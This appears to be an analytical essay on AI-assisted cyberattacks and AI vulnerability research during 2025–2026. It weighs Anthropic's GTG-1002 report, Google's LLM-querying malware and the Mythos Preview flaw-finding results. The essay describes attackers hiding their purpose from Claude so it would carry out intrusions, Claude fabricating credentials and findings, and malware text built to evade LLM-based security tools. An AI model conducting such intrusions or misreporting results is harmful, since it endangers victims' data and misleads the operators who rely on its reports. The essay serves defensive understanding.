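Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. He attributed the delay to the group's efforts to conceal its work. Over the next ten days Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts could therefore have been active for more than three weeks, which is still much shorter than the nine months in the Vietnamese case. This time an automated system detected the activity, though too late to prevent the intrusions that succeeded.

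Anthropic published its findings on 13 November and corrected them the next day. It had claimed in the web summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. It changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which agrees with the full report. At three per second, 5,000 requests would take about 28 minutes, compared with a few seconds at most at the rate first claimed.

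Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing, and Anthropic treats it as proof that Claude was working autonomously. The rate is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but little evidence of how much Claude achieved, since an ordinary network scanner also works faster than any human.

CyberScoop made a different error when it wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations. The group had targeted roughly 30, and Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of intrusions.

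### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The best-known figure from the campaign is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but Anthropic has not always used it to measure the same thing. In the full report, Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the "tactical work" to Claude and 10–20% of "total effort" to the operators. In the web summary, the figure is a share of "the campaign". In his written statement to Congress, Graham described it as a share of the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken statement he described it as a share of the work that had previously required humans.

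Tactical work excludes planning, which total effort presumably includes. A share of tasks depends on how one divides up the work. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it has not published the calculation.

The full report contains two example sequences of steps, with times for Claude and for the operator. One covers finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the other covers extracting a database. Readers can use these to calculate the operator's share of the time and of the listed steps.

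| Sequence | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of time | Operator's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The lowest figures for the operator's share of the time combine the operator's shortest time with Claude's longest, and the highest do the reverse. Both combinations are probably unusual. If longer runs had longer reviews, the operator's share was about 3–5% and Claude's was around 95%, well above the published figure.

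The count of steps fits the "80 to 90 percent" figure better. Claude carried out 14 of the 16 steps in one sequence (87.5%) and 9 of the 11 in the other (82%). Anthropic does not say that it counted this way, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the figure is best understood as a rough share of the steps in an operation.

Share of time is a poor measure of who contributed what, because it depends on how fast the model and its tools run. If Claude had taken twice as long to do the same work, its share would have risen though it contributed no more. The count of the operators' minutes may also be incomplete. Carefully checking every claimed result from up to six hours of automated work would be difficult in 5–20 minutes, so the operators either took some results on trust or did much of the checking at other times.

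Counting steps avoids that problem but treats all steps as equal. In the vulnerability sequence, listing the services on a network counts as much as approving the break-in. The count also depends on how finely one divides the work. If Anthropic had described Claude's part in seven broader steps instead of 14, the operator's share would have risen from 12.5% to 22%, even though everyone had done the same work.

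Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, which apparently means per target. That would be 120 to 180 decisions for 30 targets if every operation had run to the end, but most did not. By this measure the operators kept nearly all the control. They chose the victims and decided whether to break in. Uren describes Claude as doing the "hands on keyboard" work while people made what he calls management-level decisions, such as accepting a risk or setting priorities for intelligence collection.

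Claude made smaller decisions, such as which flaw to test and which accounts to look at. Some of these may have mattered a great deal, since the operators could approve only the options Claude had found and reported. Their approval also matters less if they nearly always gave it, and Anthropic does not say how often they refused.

It is also unclear why the operators kept the approvals. Graham listed them among the campaign's limitations and said that the attack still fundamentally needed a human to progress. Claude's false findings are one reason to believe this. But a spy agency might want a person to approve each break-in even with a very capable agent, because a careless intrusion into a foreign government can have political consequences. If the approvals were mainly a matter of policy, a more reckless group could drop many of them.

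Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which later heard Graham's testimony, called it "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That seems a better description than Anthropic's claim of an attack "without substantial human intervention", which is accurate for the routine steps but misleading about the decisions.

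A further problem is that the figure probably leaves out the construction of the framework. Anthropic based its estimate on activity it could observe once the operation was running. If a share s of the human labour disappears, the labour that remains is 1 − s, and the saving is a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

The human work falls by a factor of 5 if AI does 80% of the total and by a factor of 10 if it does 90%. Klein and Graham both estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of about ten, which is at the top of this range. Their estimate is also close to the tenfold cost reduction that Google had set as a danger threshold for its own models, although Google meant the overall cost of high-impact attacks, including preparation.

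Preparation time can change the result a lot. As an invented example, suppose a campaign would take ten people two weeks, or 800 working hours, while one operator with the framework needs 80 hours, and that three people spent four weeks, or 480 hours, building the framework. The first campaign then takes 560 human hours, only 30% fewer. After five campaigns the total is 880 hours instead of 4,000, a 4.5-fold saving, which approaches tenfold with further use. So the uplift from one campaign could be modest even if Claude did 90% of the steps, while a group that reused its framework or shared it with others would gain much more. Anthropic disrupted GTG-1002 early, but later found other attackers using Claude in cyber operations in 2026.

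The value of the saved labor also depends on the attacker. A state-sponsored group can probably find ten skilled people, so for GTG-1002 the main benefit may have been freeing them to work on other targets. The extortionist in the August case seems to have worked alone and might never have assembled such a team. GTG-2002 may therefore have gained more from AI than GTG-1002, even though a human was more closely involved throughout.

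## November and December 2025: the dispute over Anthropic's report

After Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wrote on X that such attacks would "destroy us" unless Congress made AI regulation a priority. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), which quoted him, called the attack "fully automated", a description that Klein rejected. Many security specialists, however, found the report thin, exaggerated or self-serving. These complaints need separate answers, because the report could be true even if nobody can check it or Anthropic profits from it.

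### Evidence that outsiders could not check

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an address or file signature, that help others recognise an attack. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who said that threat reports normally include domain names, file signatures, the attackers' tools and a mapping to MITRE's catalogue of techniques, and who found none of these in Anthropic's report.

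Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. In December Graham told Congress that the company had also taken steps to share them with other leading AI developers. This sharing makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the campaign, since several expert teams could have noticed if the indicators matched no real activity. Organisations outside those agreements still could not use the indicators to search their own networks for the same intruder.

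Public indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. A file signature can show that a particular intruder was in a network, but not whether a person or an agent was issuing the commands. To judge that, outsiders would need material such as the prompts, code samples and failures that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that nobody outside knew how often people had intervened, which tasks AI had accelerated, or which tasks standard tools could have done as well.

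The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity published in October 2025 about a different group, also apparently linked to China. Unlike Anthropic's report, Volexity's included indicators of compromise. Volexity concluded with high confidence that the group used language models, but it inferred this from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, and it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Anthropic could see directly how its model was used, but it asked the public to trust its account of the attacks.

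Outsiders can't verify the attribution to China either. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Graham relied mainly on technical evidence from the network through which the group had reached Claude. He added that the operators took lunch breaks at the usual time in China, but an impostor could easily imitate that.

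Later disclosures partly addressed this objection. Anthropic published indicators for other operations in its September 2026 report, and Guru and colleagues' count of GTG-1002's techniques provided some of the mapping that djnn had found missing. The public still has no indicators for GTG-1002 itself to compare with other records.

### How much Claude did alone

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make AI models do what nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted him asking why attackers would get what they wanted "90% of the time" when everyone else had to put up with flattery, stonewalling and "acid trips".

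This misreads the figure. Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80–90% of the work, not that it succeeded 90% of the time. Most of the attempted intrusions failed and Claude made up some of its results, so the attackers apparently had much the same trouble as Tentler. They also put a lot of work into the framework and into hiding their purpose from Claude, which an ordinary user would not do.

Other people could also get such results. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 with a publicly available version of ChatGPT, and had used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* cited Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, but said such software still needs a good deal of human expertise.

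CyberScoop's own objection is harder to answer. It counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack at which a person checked Claude's output or sent the model back to work. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept for similar reasons. She called the operation a hybrid in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, and said that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the story plausible, including the false findings and the low success rate, but thought it was probably overstated.

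Mitrokotsa's point about scripts matters most here, because it concerns what the attackers could have done without Claude. A script follows steps that its author wrote in advance, and it tends to fail when it meets something the author didn't foresee. By Anthropic's account, Claude read results from unfamiliar networks, chose what to try next and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Conventional scripts would struggle especially with sorting the data. But a script doesn't invent passwords, and it may well be the better tool for scanning a large network. The right comparison is between a skilled team with good scripts and one operator with Claude. Klein's estimate that the campaign would have taken about ten people doesn't settle this, because he didn't say how much automation those ten would have had.

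By December Anthropic was acknowledging the human role, but two members of Congress still described the campaign in stronger terms. Three weeks after the House Committee on Homeland Security had called it "partially autonomous", Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees at the hearing, said the campaign showed that complex attacks could run with "little-to-no human intervention". According to the committee's record of the hearing, another member, Seth Magaziner, called the campaign the first known AI-powered attack "against our country". Graham's written statement mentions only "foreign governments and global companies" as targets.

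### Old techniques and few successes

Beaumont also argued that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Their tools were common, and defenders already knew how to detect them. Daniel Card, another security professional, similarly complained that most organisations can't get people to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers already wreck these organisations with simple scripts. He asked why anyone should worry about "mega AI" when the old methods work so well.

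This objection is in some tension with the one about indicators. If existing defences already detect the tools, defenders lost less when Anthropic withheld this group's traces.

The best replies accept the report's facts and disagree about what follows from them. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, told TechRadar that there was nothing new to defend against, but that defenders would have much less time to spot an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary", but that he was scared by how much the AI drove their orchestration. This middle position seems right. A victim loses as much data to an old technique as to a new one, so the lack of novelty is weak evidence about harm. It does suggest that GTG-1002 had not gained an ability that skilled attackers lacked before.

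How much the extra speed matters depends on the stage of the attack. Michael Coates, an investor who once led security at Mozilla, gave Congress figures from Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of vulnerabilities in devices at the edge of their networks, and the median fix took 32 days. For vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, attackers could begin mass exploitation within a median of 5 days. The two medians cover somewhat different sets of flaws, but together they suggest that attackers already had a window of about 27 days. If AI cut the 5 days to 1, the window would grow to 31 days, a modest gain of about 15%.

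Speed probably matters more after the break-in, when defenders are trying to catch the intruder before he reaches anything valuable. Coates expected the time they have to do this to shrink dramatically. He also expected small businesses, hospitals and schools to increasingly face the kind of attack that had mostly threatened critical infrastructure. He offered no cases, but Card's complaint gives some support to his prediction. If simple methods are enough to defeat most organisations, they are protected partly because skilled attackers have limited time and prefer richer targets. An agent that did the routine work would weaken that protection even if it never invented a technique.

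### Who gained from the story

Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* also reported doubts about the claim's accuracy and the motive behind it.

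Anthropic's record gave critics some reason for suspicion. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, claimed that its Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have made up both the flaw and the fix. Clinton answered that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. In November 2025, the mistaken figure of thousands of requests per second also made Claude look more impressive than it was.

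LeCun's specific charge fits less well with what Anthropic later requested. In his prepared statement, Graham asked Congress to give government testing of AI models a legal basis and to improve the sharing of threat information. He also supported transparency standards for the largest AI developers, which would apply to Anthropic itself, and controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He did not ask for limits on open-weight models. But chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in part of what it requested. LeCun also had a commercial interest, since Meta had released open-weight models.

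Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate how capable Claude was and to present the case as a historic first. Those claims call for caution, although a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that they are false. Anthropic had less reason to invent embarrassing details, such as the attackers deceiving Claude or Claude making up credentials, so those admissions deserve more trust.

Some observers wondered about the attackers' motives. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build something in-house, and that the attackers must have wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Graham offered a simpler explanation, that the American model was better. The group's efforts to hide fit his explanation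 better than Saade's, although a group that wanted publicity might still have hidden until it had finished some of the work.

### Google's report on malware that calls a language model

Eight days before Anthropic's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that contacts a language model while it runs. This malware was less powerful than what Anthropic reported, but the evidence for it was easier to check. It sends a written request to a model and runs whatever code comes back, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions in its own code. Because the returned code can be different each time, this in principle helps the malware avoid security software that looks for known code.

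Google listed five families of malware with "novel AI capabilities", three of which it had observed in real operations. One of those three, FRUITSHELL, does not appear to generate anything with a model. It contains text meant to get it past security systems that themselves use language models. The other four do use a model:

| Malware | What the model does | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | writes commands that gather system information and documents | observed in operations |
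| QUIETVAULT | searches an infected computer for further passwords and keys, through AI tools already installed there | observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | rewrites the malware's own code to avoid detection | experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | writes scripts that explore, steal and encrypt files | experimental |

In June 2025 Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was disguised as an image generator. In the background it queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, for commands, ran them without any check, and sent the collected data to the attackers. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

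Google doesn't say what APT28 stole or how many victims it had. The commands were routine, and a competent programmer could have written them into the malware beforehand. Because it relies on a model, the malware also gets no commands if it loses access to the service, and nobody is there to correct a bad command. Unless the changing code helped the malware escape detection, which Google doesn't report, the model probably added little.

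PROMPTFLUX was weaker still. Its author had switched off the function that let it rewrite itself, and Google judged that in its current state it could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google called AI-enabled malware of this kind "nascent" but expected to see more of it.

Google's headline claim, that attackers had moved on from productivity gains to deploying AI-enabled malware, was stronger than this evidence. On the same day, Joyce (2025), the head of Google's threat intelligence, wrote more cautiously in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that attackers were experimenting with deploying such malware. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president who testified alongside Graham, used the stronger wording in his speech to Congress and the more cautious wording in his written statement. Google also said that in much of the other activity in its November report, attackers were still gaining productivity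 rather than novel capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, still described productivity gains and "proofs of concept" in the last quarter of 2025.

Google also found that the criminal market for AI tools had matured during 2025. Almost every notable tool on offer was advertised as helping with phishing. The advertisements don't establish that the tools work, only what sellers thought they could sell, but they suggest that ordinary criminals wanted better phishing emails more than tools that could break into systems autonomously.

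### What a developer can and cannot see

A developer sees much more of an attack when the attackers use its coding agent than when they only ask its chatbot for advice. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. Anthropic could not see what they did with the answers. Once they used Claude Code to run the commands, much of the break-in passed through Anthropic's systems. The GTG-1002 report is therefore based on better records than the threat reports of 2024 and early 2025, an advantage that the critics mostly overlooked.

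Attackers can also give themselves away. An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

But the developer doesn't see what the same attackers do with other models or by hand, or how they use the stolen data. It also has to verify what Claude says in its records. If Claude reports that a password worked, the investigators can't assume it did, just as the attackers couldn't, and have to find the actual response from the victim's system or ask the victim. Since some campaigns go undetected, even honest and careful threat reports can't show how common such campaigns are.

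PROMPTSTEAL used a Chinese open-weight model through another company's service, so traffic to Gemini or Claude would not have revealed it. Graham made a related point to Congress while arguing for chip controls. He said Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 only because the group used Anthropic's systems, and that if Chinese models became as good as American ones, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". His point about the limits of Anthropic's evidence holds whether or not chip controls are good policy.

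The most useful missing evidence about GTG-1002 would come from the victims. A company that the group broke into could compare its own logs with Anthropic's timeline and say how well defended the entry point was, whether anyone noticed the intruder, and what the stolen data was worth. But Anthropic has not named the victims, so outsiders don't know whom to ask.

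## 2024 to 2026: AI that finds software flaws

GTG-1002 broke into networks with ordinary tools, so its campaign is weak evidence about whether AI can give attackers new ones. Google, Anthropic and others tested this more directly by having models search widely used programs for unreported vulnerabilities. These results are easier for outsiders to check than an account of an intrusion, because a program's maintainers can check whether a flaw is real by rerunning the test that triggers it.

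Finding a flaw does no damage by itself. Someone has to turn it into a working exploit and use that against a system whose owner has not installed a fix. Models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them, and there are still very few public cases in which a flaw found with AI led to a loss.

### How a model searches for flaws

Before language models, the main automatic method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is fast but involves no understanding of the code, so it can miss a mistake that appears only under a rare combination of conditions. A model can read the code and try to work out those conditions.

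*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure for finding software flaws. An agent receives a copy of the program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test it. If the hypothesis is wrong, the agent revises it or looks elsewhere. At the end, the agent either reports a flaw and a way to trigger it or reports that it found nothing. Many agents work in parallel on different parts of the program, and a final agent discards reports that are correct but unimportant.

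Language models sometimes describe convincing flaws that don't exist, much as Claude invented credentials for GTG-1002. An automatic check removes many of these false reports. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and a standard tool can detect these while the program runs. The tool's result shows the agent immediately whether it was right, so it can keep trying without waiting for a person. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, credit such checks with helping Claude find flaws in the Firefox browser.

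The check also saves a lot of human work. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real, and a person needs two hours to examine each one. People would spend 40 hours for every real flaw. If a tool rejected all the false reports, they would spend two.

Confirming a memory error doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit it. All 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, described real bugs, but only 22 counted as vulnerabilities. Automatic checks are also harder to build for logic errors, such as a rule that lets the wrong person log in, because nothing crashes and someone has to define what the program should have done. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, so their very low rate of false reports may not carry over to other kinds of flaw.

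### Google's Big Sleep and the DARPA competition

Big Sleep is an agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first real find, a memory error in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. The team reported the error in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. According to *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) on Simon Willison's Weblog, the system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the fix came before the faulty code reached a release.

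SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reports that Google's researchers could not find the same flaw by traditional fuzzing. But Hasnain, in a post also titled *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team's view that a fuzzer built for that program would probably be "at least as effective". Big Sleep also looked for variants of flaws that people had already found, which is probably easier than starting from nothing.

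In July 2025, Google's *A summer of security* reported that Big Sleep had found a critical SQLite flaw "known only to threat actors", and that Google had stopped an attack before it began. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, though its threat analysts had supplied the intelligence that started the search. According to The Hacker News (2025), SQLite's maintainers described the flaw more modestly, saying that an attacker first needed a way to feed his own commands to the database.

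Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed, but not that anyone was about to use it. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give details. If Google is right, attackers found the flaw first, and the AI agent helped defenders find it before anyone used it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws the organisers had planted in open-source programs. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they could count how many each system missed. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so the results from Google and Anthropic show what the models found but not what share of the flaws they missed. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of inspection.

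### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox

By late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all the tasks in CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted a harder test and chose Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data. The team then asked it to find new flaws in the current version, which it could not have memorised.

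After twenty minutes, Claude reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. By the time the team had validated and submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Over two weeks in January 2026, Claude found what Mozilla counted as 22 vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reports that fourteen were of high severity, seven moderate and one low. The whole effort covered nearly 6,000 files. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs Claude had found, including the 22.

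Anthropic wrote that the 14 high-severity flaws amounted to "almost a fifth" of all those fixed in Firefox in 2025. In other words, one short search turned up about as many as Mozilla would fix in ten weeks at its 2025 rate. The comparison doesn't mean that Claude found a fifth of the flaws fixed in 2025.

The team then tested whether Claude could exploit the flaws to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. Claude succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of Firefox's normal protections, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one part of the browser.

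In work published on 6 March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that AI models were better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. They thought this gap was unlikely to last very long. A month later, Anthropic announced a model that largely closed it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It offered the model to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain important software, and committed $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to let defenders fix their software before models with similar abilities became widely available. The programme had about 50 partners in its first weeks, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that the programme later added roughly 150 organisations in more than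 15 countries.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox exploit test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two. The test environment again lacked the browser's sandbox. In a separate case, the model combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox. Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws were not yet fixed.

Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. The team graded the worst crash on a five-step scale, from an ordinary crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 reached at most the third step, once each. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs. That is a rate of about 0.14%, but an attacker who can afford thousands of runs needs only one success against the right program.

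The search could be cheap. One find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an outsider repeatedly crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Even the full cost is well below the hundreds of thousands of pounds that the NCSC reported as a possible price for a zero-day in 2016. The comparison is loose because buyers pay such prices for a way into a system, and this flaw only crashes it.

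Some of the flaws were of limited use to an attacker. Years of fuzzing had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that plays video, but the team thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a serious memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but it could not build a working exploit.

The strongest evidence that AI helps beginners develop attacks comes from Anthropic engineers with no formal security training. They asked the model in the evening to find a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. The GTG-2002 case left this kind of help in doubt because the attacker was probably already skilled. But Carlini and colleagues give no success rate, and the engineers worked at an AI company with access to a model that criminals could not use. Britain's AI Security Institute separately tested whether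 the model could carry out whole attacks in simulated networks.

Mozilla provided the best outside confirmation. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of the model. That is about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 found, though the two searches may have differed in size. Mozilla also said it had seen no bugs "that couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model therefore seems to find more flaws faster, rather than flaws that no human could find. This can still greatly help an attacker who doesn't employ elite researchers.

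### What experts confirmed and maintainers patched

Anthropic's figures for the whole programme are much larger and harder to check. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most were in the partners' own software, where outsiders cannot count them.

According to public figures, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The May sample, which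 was larger and limited to the model's most serious claims, suggests that the headline numbers considerably overstate the danger.

Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found a similar gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among the findings that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

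Readers can also compare reports with fixes in the public record. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the 22 May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the 2 November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
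| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 21 reports a day, and the number of patched flaws rose by about three a day. The number of unpatched reports tripled, even though the share of reports that led to a patch doubled. Not all of the 4,458 unpatched reports describe dangerous flaws. Some are recent, some are probably mistaken, and others describe flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix because an attacker could hardly ever reach them. In May, Anthropic also thought it was missing some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them.

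Many more findings had not reached a maintainer. By November Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings to maintainers after outside review and another 3,225 without it. Human review remained the slowest step before disclosure.

Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can hold it to its claims. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. A match proves that the company had the document when it published the fingerprint, but not that the document's contents are correct. When Garrity compared Anthropic's totals, its headline figure was 421 patched flaws, but its public ledger marked only 202 as fixed.

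He also doubted the company's high rate of valid findings because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker because a withdrawn entry may still describe a real flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new fingerprint.

### A criminal zero-day and an exploit workshop run by students

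In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had, for the first time, found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were jointly planning to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The attackers still needed a valid password for each victim. Google worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and disrupt the operation, and said this "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

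Google had no logs of a conversation with a model. It inferred AI use from the exploit itself, which contained textbook-style explanations, very tidy formatting and an invented severity score. Google was highly confident that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The style is good evidence that a model wrote much of the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's main argument that a model had helped find the flaw was the type of flaw. The programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, an error that fuzzers usually miss and language models are good at noticing. This makes it plausible that a model helped find the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

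Google found an exploit and evidence of a plan to use it, but reported no victims. The case shows that attackers, as well as companies and researchers, use AI to develop zero-day exploits, but not how much damage those exploits cause.

Anthropic had better records of how a group it calls GTG-10007 worked, because the group used Claude. Anthropic described the case in September 2026. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. They were not beginners, and one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive cyber operations job at another.

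The group ran automated research around the clock. Agents examined the software of security products and of network appliances, which connect and protect an organisation's network, and tested their ideas on copies in a private lab. One workflow aimed at network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic does not say how many proved real. In a separate effort against a major intrusion-detection product, the group validated several previously unknown flaws in its own lab. It also built working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to use exploits on appliances belonging to several governments.

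GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic says the operators got into some networks through weak or stolen credentials and exposed management pages, as many intruders did before AI. It does not say that a zero-day led to any of these breaches.

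A smaller case in the same report links a new flaw more directly to a break-in. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, and took over at least four sites with it. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the weakness.

None of these attackers appear to have used Mythos Preview, since Anthropic found only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the cyber operations it described. Restricting the strongest model may have kept its better exploits away from them, but it did not stop GTG-10007 from searching for flaws at scale. Carlini and colleagues had written in April that models already on general release were "extremely competent" at finding vulnerabilities. They meant to encourage defenders, but the point applied equally to attackers.

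### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

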